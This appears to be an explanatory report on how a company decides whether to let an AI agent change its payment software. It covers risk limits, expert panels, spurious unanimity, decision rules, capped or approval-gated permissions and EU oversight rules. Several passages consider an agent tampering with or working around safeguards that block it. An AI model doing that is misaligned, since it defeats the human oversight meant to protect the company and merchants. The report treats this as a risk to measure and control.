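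Separate views are much easier to score than a range, provided each school makes its own predictions. Before the rehearsal, the company could ask each school how often the agent will tamper with a safeguard that blocks it. Suppose the first school says 1% of the time and the second says 20%, and the company initially gives the second school a one-in-three chance of being right. If the agent never tampers in twenty trials, the second school's chance of being right falls to below 1%, and the combined probability of an incident is about 3%. If the agent tampers twice, that chance rises to 81% and the combined probability to 8.7%.

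## Turning the judgments into a permission

Turning an estimate into a decision requires comparing it with a limit. After the checks on the six experts' answers, the company's average was 5.3%, just above its limit of 5%. A small change in the limit would reverse the decision, so the company needs to set the limit as carefully as it makes the estimate.

### Where the 5% comes from

The limit is the probability at which the expected cost of an incident equals the benefit of the permission:

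tolerable limit = benefit / loss = $100,000 / $2,000,000 = 5%.

This assumes that the company keeps the benefit even if an incident occurs. If an incident would also wipe out the benefit, the limit is 4.8% ($100,000 divided by $2.1 million). The formula also treats losing $2 million as exactly twenty times as bad as losing $100,000. A company with only $3 million in reserve should set a lower limit, because it could not survive two incidents.

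The limit moves much further when the company counts other people's losses. Suppose the $2 million covers only the company's own losses, and merchants would lose another $2 million in sales. The merchants might consider their loss as bad as losing $8 million, because some of them would go out of business.

| Losses counted | Total loss | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The company's | $2 million | 5% |
| The company's, plus the merchants' lost sales | $4 million | 2.5% |
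| The company's, plus the merchants' loss as they value it | $10 million | 1% |

The four experts who expect only ordinary coding mistakes put the probability at 3% on average. That estimate is within the limit in the top row but exceeds the other two, so the decision depends on which limit applies. A merchant who gains nothing from the agent could reasonably refuse any risk. If the company promises to repay lost sales, the limit based on its own costs falls to 2.5%, and whoever grants the permission then has a financial reason to count those sales.

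The experts who estimate the probabilities should not set the limit, because knowing how payment systems fail gives them no authority to decide what merchants should put up with. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, separates the two jobs. According to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, assessors describe the uncertainty and decision-makers decide how much certainty they need, because that decision involves weighing the science against economics, law and social values. Assessors should also avoid words such as "negligible", which imply that a probability is acceptable.

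EFSA suggests that decision-makers state the required certainty in advance where they can. The company should name one executive who will answer for an outage, have that person hear from the merchants, and get the limit in writing before anyone opens the estimates. This order matters because an executive who has already seen the 5.3% estimate could raise the limit above it by finding only another $7,000 of benefit.

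The people doing the two jobs still need some conversation with each other. An engineer may know, for example, that the $2 million leaves out a penalty in the company's contract with its bank.

### Unanimous votes for opposite reasons

If the company's directors vote on the permission, each compares their own probability with their own limit. The vote therefore merges beliefs about the agent with views about acceptable risk, and the result can be misleading even when all the directors agree.

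| | Probability of an incident | Weight of loss to benefit | Limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 50 to 1 | 2% | Approve |
| Ben | 20% | 4 to 1 | 25% | Approve |
| Average of their probabilities and weights | 10.5% | 27 to 1 | 3.7% | Refuse |

Both directors approve, but combining their average belief with their average weight gives a clear refusal. Ana approves because she thinks an incident is very unlikely, and Ben because he thinks one would do fairly little harm, but each rejects the other's reason. If tests then showed that the probability was 10%, Ana would withdraw her approval, because that is five times her limit.

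Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, uses the term spurious unanimity for this kind of agreement, in which people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. In his example, a poor country must decide whether to accept a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. One group expects the bridge to bring in enough goods and people to end the country's traditional way of life, and welcomes that. The other group values that way of life and expects too little traffic to disturb it. Both groups want the bridge, but one is bound to be disappointed. Mongin concludes that an international organization should not fund the bridge on the basis of that agreement.

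No voting or averaging scheme removes the problem. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered groups that derive shared probabilities only from the members' probabilities and shared values only from the members' values, then choose the option with the best expected result. They added two conditions that look harmless: the group must adopt any probability that all members share, and it must never choose an option when everyone prefers another. They proved that the group's probabilities must then always match those of one particular member, a dictator.

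One requirement has to be dropped, and Mongin would drop the rule that unanimous preferences always bind the group. Later work supports this choice by showing what a weaker rule allows. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler restate the unanimity condition so that a group can take one weighted average of its members' beliefs and another of their values. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also requires the group to stay consistent when it learns new evidence, and finds that it must then average values but combine beliefs geometrically, as the logarithmic pool does. For Ana and Ben, that pool gives 4.8%, which is still above 3.7%.

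Using ranges of probabilities instead of single figures does not avoid the conflict either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a related unanimity principle can conflict with respecting people's tastes even when everyone accepts the same set of probabilities.

The averages in the table do not prove that refusal is right, because the company could average the directors' limits (2% and 25%) instead of their weights. The limit would then be 13.5%, and the permission would pass. Averaging the weights treats the two directors as caring equally about the benefit, while averaging the limits treats them as caring equally about the loss. No test of the agent can show which method is correct. This is another reason to have one accountable person choose the limit instead of calculating it from a poll.

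There is a good case for respecting even spurious unanimity when the voters bear all the risk themselves, since refusing them because their reasons differ can seem high-handed. But Ana and Ben are voting on a risk to merchants. If the company wants several directors to share the decision, they should agree on the limit first and then compare it with the experts' estimate.

### Five rules for a range of estimates

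The executive may still face a range of probabilities. The table applies five possible rules to the six original answers, which run from 0.5% to 30%.

| Rule | Result | Decision | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average: compare the mean with the limit | 8.1% | Refuse | One badly mistaken answer can decide the outcome |
| Majority: count each answer as a vote | Four at or below the limit, two above | Grant | A minority may be right about a large danger |
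| Veto: refuse if any answer is above the limit | Two above | Refuse | One mistaken or self-interested expert can block a useful agent |
| Worst credible case: assume the highest defensible estimate is true | 30%, an expected cost of $600,000 | Refuse | The company gives up benefits to avoid something that may be very unlikely |
| Minimax regret: choose the option with the smallest possible regret | Up to $90,000 for refusing, up to $500,000 for granting | Refuse | Only the lowest and highest answers count |

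The corrected answers, which run from 1% to 10%, lead to the same five decisions.

Regret is the difference between the value of the chosen option and that of the best option. If the true probability is 0.5%, the permission is worth $90,000 after the expected cost of an incident, so the regret from refusing it is $90,000. If the true probability is 30%, granting the permission loses $500,000 on average, so the regret from granting it is $500,000. With only these two options, the rule amounts to comparing the limit with the midpoint between the lowest and highest answers, here 15.25%, so the four answers in between make no difference.

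Only the majority rule grants the permission. It can hide a minority's warning, as in Anthropic's surveys, and it would still grant the permission if the two worried experts had said 90%.

A veto becomes stricter as the panel grows. Suppose each expert has a 10% chance of wrongly placing a safe agent above the limit, and their mistakes are unrelated. A panel of six would block a safe agent 47% of the time, and a panel of twelve would block it 72% of the time. A company using this rule would have reason to consult fewer people. It could instead let each expert delay the decision until someone has checked a specific danger, such as an exposed access token.

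The worst-case rule makes sense when a loss would be ruinous or would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. It requires someone to judge which estimates are credible, as the evaluators do in the SSHAC process for earthquake studies. For a loss the company can absorb and repay, the average is the better rule because it is the only one of the five that uses all the answers to estimate the expected cost.

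### Permissions between yes and no

The company can give an agent partial permission. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a way for their employer, the oil company ExxonMobil, to decide how much autonomy to allow. Reviewers first assess what the agent can do, which sets the highest level of autonomy they will consider. They then look for a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, where a person starts every task, the agent needs a redesign.

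Zheng and colleagues' middle level requires an agent to get a person's approval for an action unless the organization can reverse the action or otherwise limit the damage. They expect most real applications to stay at or below that level. They demonstrate the procedure on one data engineering agent, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works. The procedure leaves the decision about whether the risk is acceptable to the organization's existing risk assessment, so it does not replace the limit.

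The next table shows two intermediate permissions for the payment agent, with invented figures. The estimates come from the company's two groups of experts, those who expect coding mistakes and those who expect the agent to work around safeguards.

| Permission | Benefit | Loss from an incident | Limit | The two schools' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $100,000 | $2 million | 5% | 3% and 10% |
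| A person approves any change to the safeguards' settings | $85,000 | $2 million | 4.25% | 3% and 4% |
| The agent's changes reach only a fifth of payments | $60,000 | $400,000 | 15% | 3% and 10% |

With either intermediate permission, both schools' estimates are below the limit, so the company can act without first settling which school is right.

Requiring approval for irreversible actions makes an incident less likely. Whether an action is reversible depends on its setting. In Zheng and colleagues' examples, people can undo changes that a coding agent saves to a version-controlled store, but often can't undo commands that an agent sends to a chemical plant. The company can restore old payment code within minutes, but that doesn't recover the sales a merchant lost on Friday. It should therefore classify actions by whether it can undo their consequences. It should also always require approval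 for changes to the automatic reversal, since automatic reversal makes the other changes safe to try.

A cap limits the loss an agent can cause. For an agent that issues refunds or buys computing power, it can be a daily spending limit. For the payment agent, it is the share of payments that a change can reach. With the experts' corrected average of 5.3%, the capped permission is worth about $39,000 after expected losses, compared with about $18,000 for the approval rule and a loss of about $7,000 for full permission. The cap is also the best choice under minimax regret, even with the original six answers, because its largest possible regret is only $60,000.

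A ten-day trial has roughly a ninth of the benefit and a ninth of the risk of a 90-day one, so shortening the permission does not in itself improve the balance between them. It helps only if the company learns something and can stop. The company learns very little from ten days without an incident. If each of the six original answers is equally likely to be right, those ten days lower the average only from 8.1% to 7.9%. Even 90 days without an incident lower it only to 6.9%, which is still above the limit. A trial should therefore measure things that happen often, such as faults that pass the tests or attempts to change a blocked setting. The company should decide beforehand which results would extend the trial and which would end it.

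A permission based on evidence about one agent should not carry over to a different one. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes software that continually ties an agent's authority to the evidence for it, so the authority can shrink even if the agent stays the same. For example, tests of a trading agent in calm markets no longer justify its permission during a crash, so the system might lower its trading limits, require approval for each trade or restrict it to making recommendations. The system can expand the authority again when new evidence arrives, but never beyond a ceiling that a person has set.

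Shajari also addresses the delay between permission and action, because an agent's authority may shrink while an approved order waits in a queue. The system must therefore check the order again when it executes it, and reject it if the clearance is out of date. The payment company needs the same check just before it releases each payment. Shajari tested the idea only in simulated trading, so the tests do not show that it prevents harm in other settings.

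The company could write these triggers into the permission:

- After a serious incident or near miss, at the company or at another firm with a similar agent, every change needs approval until a review is complete.
- Before the agent gets a new model, new tools or wider access, the experts give new estimates.
- If a safeguard that the estimates assumed stops working, the permission stops too.
- On 29 May 2027, the permission expires unless the executive renews it.

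### What regulators require or advise

No EU regulator gives the company a probability to use as its limit, but three sets of European rules and guidance are relevant to different parts of its decision.

EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) offers the most detailed advice on consulting experts, with step-by-step instructions for the Classical Model, a Delphi and the Sheffield method, in which experts discuss a question and try to agree on one distribution. EFSA does not say which method is best, because the studies comparing discussion with mathematical averaging contradict each other. It warns that pressing experts to agree promotes "confusion between consensus and certainty". When experts strongly disagree, it recommends reporting each group's distribution and a mathematical combination of them. The payment company would therefore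 report 3%, 10% and the 5.3% average.

EFSA wrote this guidance for its own staff, experts and contractors, so the company is free to ignore it. It still appears to be current. Lund University's *Commissioned training in Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2025), which announces four years of courses for EFSA, refers readers to it. Maurici (2025), in *Work-programme Scientific Committee cross-cutting guidance revision/development 2025-2027*, does not list it among the guidance documents under revision. The companion *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* is compulsory for EFSA's own assessments, even urgent ones.

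Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. The oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action, but an off-switch alone would hardly be enough if the engineer who could use it learned of faults only the next morning.

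These duties do not apply yet because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that edits payment software is probably not high-risk, though the company should ask a lawyer whether its payment system counts as critical digital infrastructure.

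The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to the company's problem, although it addresses developers of the most capable general-purpose models, not the businesses that use them. Its safety chapter was drafted on the assumption that its obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may comply with the AI Act in other ways, and that the Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules began on 2 August 2026.

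Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign the Code commit to defining measurable levels of risk, explaining which are acceptable, and proceeding only if their model's risks are acceptable with a safety margin. They must report to the EU's AI Office why they decided to proceed, under what foreseeable conditions their reasons would no longer hold, and whether outsiders influenced the decision. They must update the report after serious incidents, near misses or major changes to the model or its use, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models.

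The weakness is that the developers who profit from a release also choose the criteria for acceptable risk. Having to justify the criteria to a regulator limits their freedom but does not remove it. The payment company has the same conflict of interest but no regulator to review its reasons, so someone outside the department that wants the agent should do it.

The safety margin must allow for several kinds of uncertainty, including how accurate similar assessments have been. If earlier panels had led the company to expect ten incidents and twenty occurred, it could halve its limit to 2.5%. Without such a record, an extra margin could count the same worry twice, because the average already includes the high estimates.

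### Records for scoring the experts later

EFSA's elicitation guidance calls for three documents. A short report gives the result, the exact question, the experts' names and any complaints from participants. A technical report explains the process in enough detail for someone else to repeat it with different experts. A confidential summary shows each expert what they contributed. The company can combine the first two, but it needs further details to score its experts later.

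| What to record | Example | How it helps later |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question, with the agent's version and permissions | At least 10% of payments fail for four hours or longer | Shows whether an outage counts |
| Each expert's first and final answers, with dates and reasons | 0.5%, then 4% after rereading the question | Shows who was accurate and whether the checks helped |
| The evidence each expert had seen | The vendor's report, but not the incident logs | Separates poor judgment from missing information |
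| The limit and the combining rule, with a name and date | 5% and a simple average, signed before the estimates arrived | Shows that nobody chose them to fit the answers |
| What happened | 380 changes, no incident, three near misses, nobody on call for one weekend | Provides the outcome and shows whether the assumed conditions held |

The company should also decide in advance how to score the experts' estimates if it withdraws a permission early. If it stops the agent after 40 days without an incident, nobody can know whether one would have occurred within the full 90 days. Scoring that case as "no incident" would unfairly favor the experts who gave the lowest estimates.

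Refusals create a similar gap, because the company never learns whether an agent it refused would have caused an incident. It sees outcomes only for agents the panel considered fairly safe, so it may discover that experts were too optimistic about those agents but not that they were too pessimistic about the ones it refused. To score both kinds of mistake, it should also have the experts forecast the results of rehearsals and capped trials, including those for agents it refuses.

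Even complete records take time to become useful. Suppose one expert gives a 2% probability of an incident for each of twenty similar permissions, another gives 10%, and no incidents occur. If the outcomes are independent, that result had a 67% chance under the first expert's estimate and a 12% chance under the second's. Twenty permissions without an incident would therefore favour the first estimate by about 5.5 to 1, while one would favour it by only 1.09 to 1.
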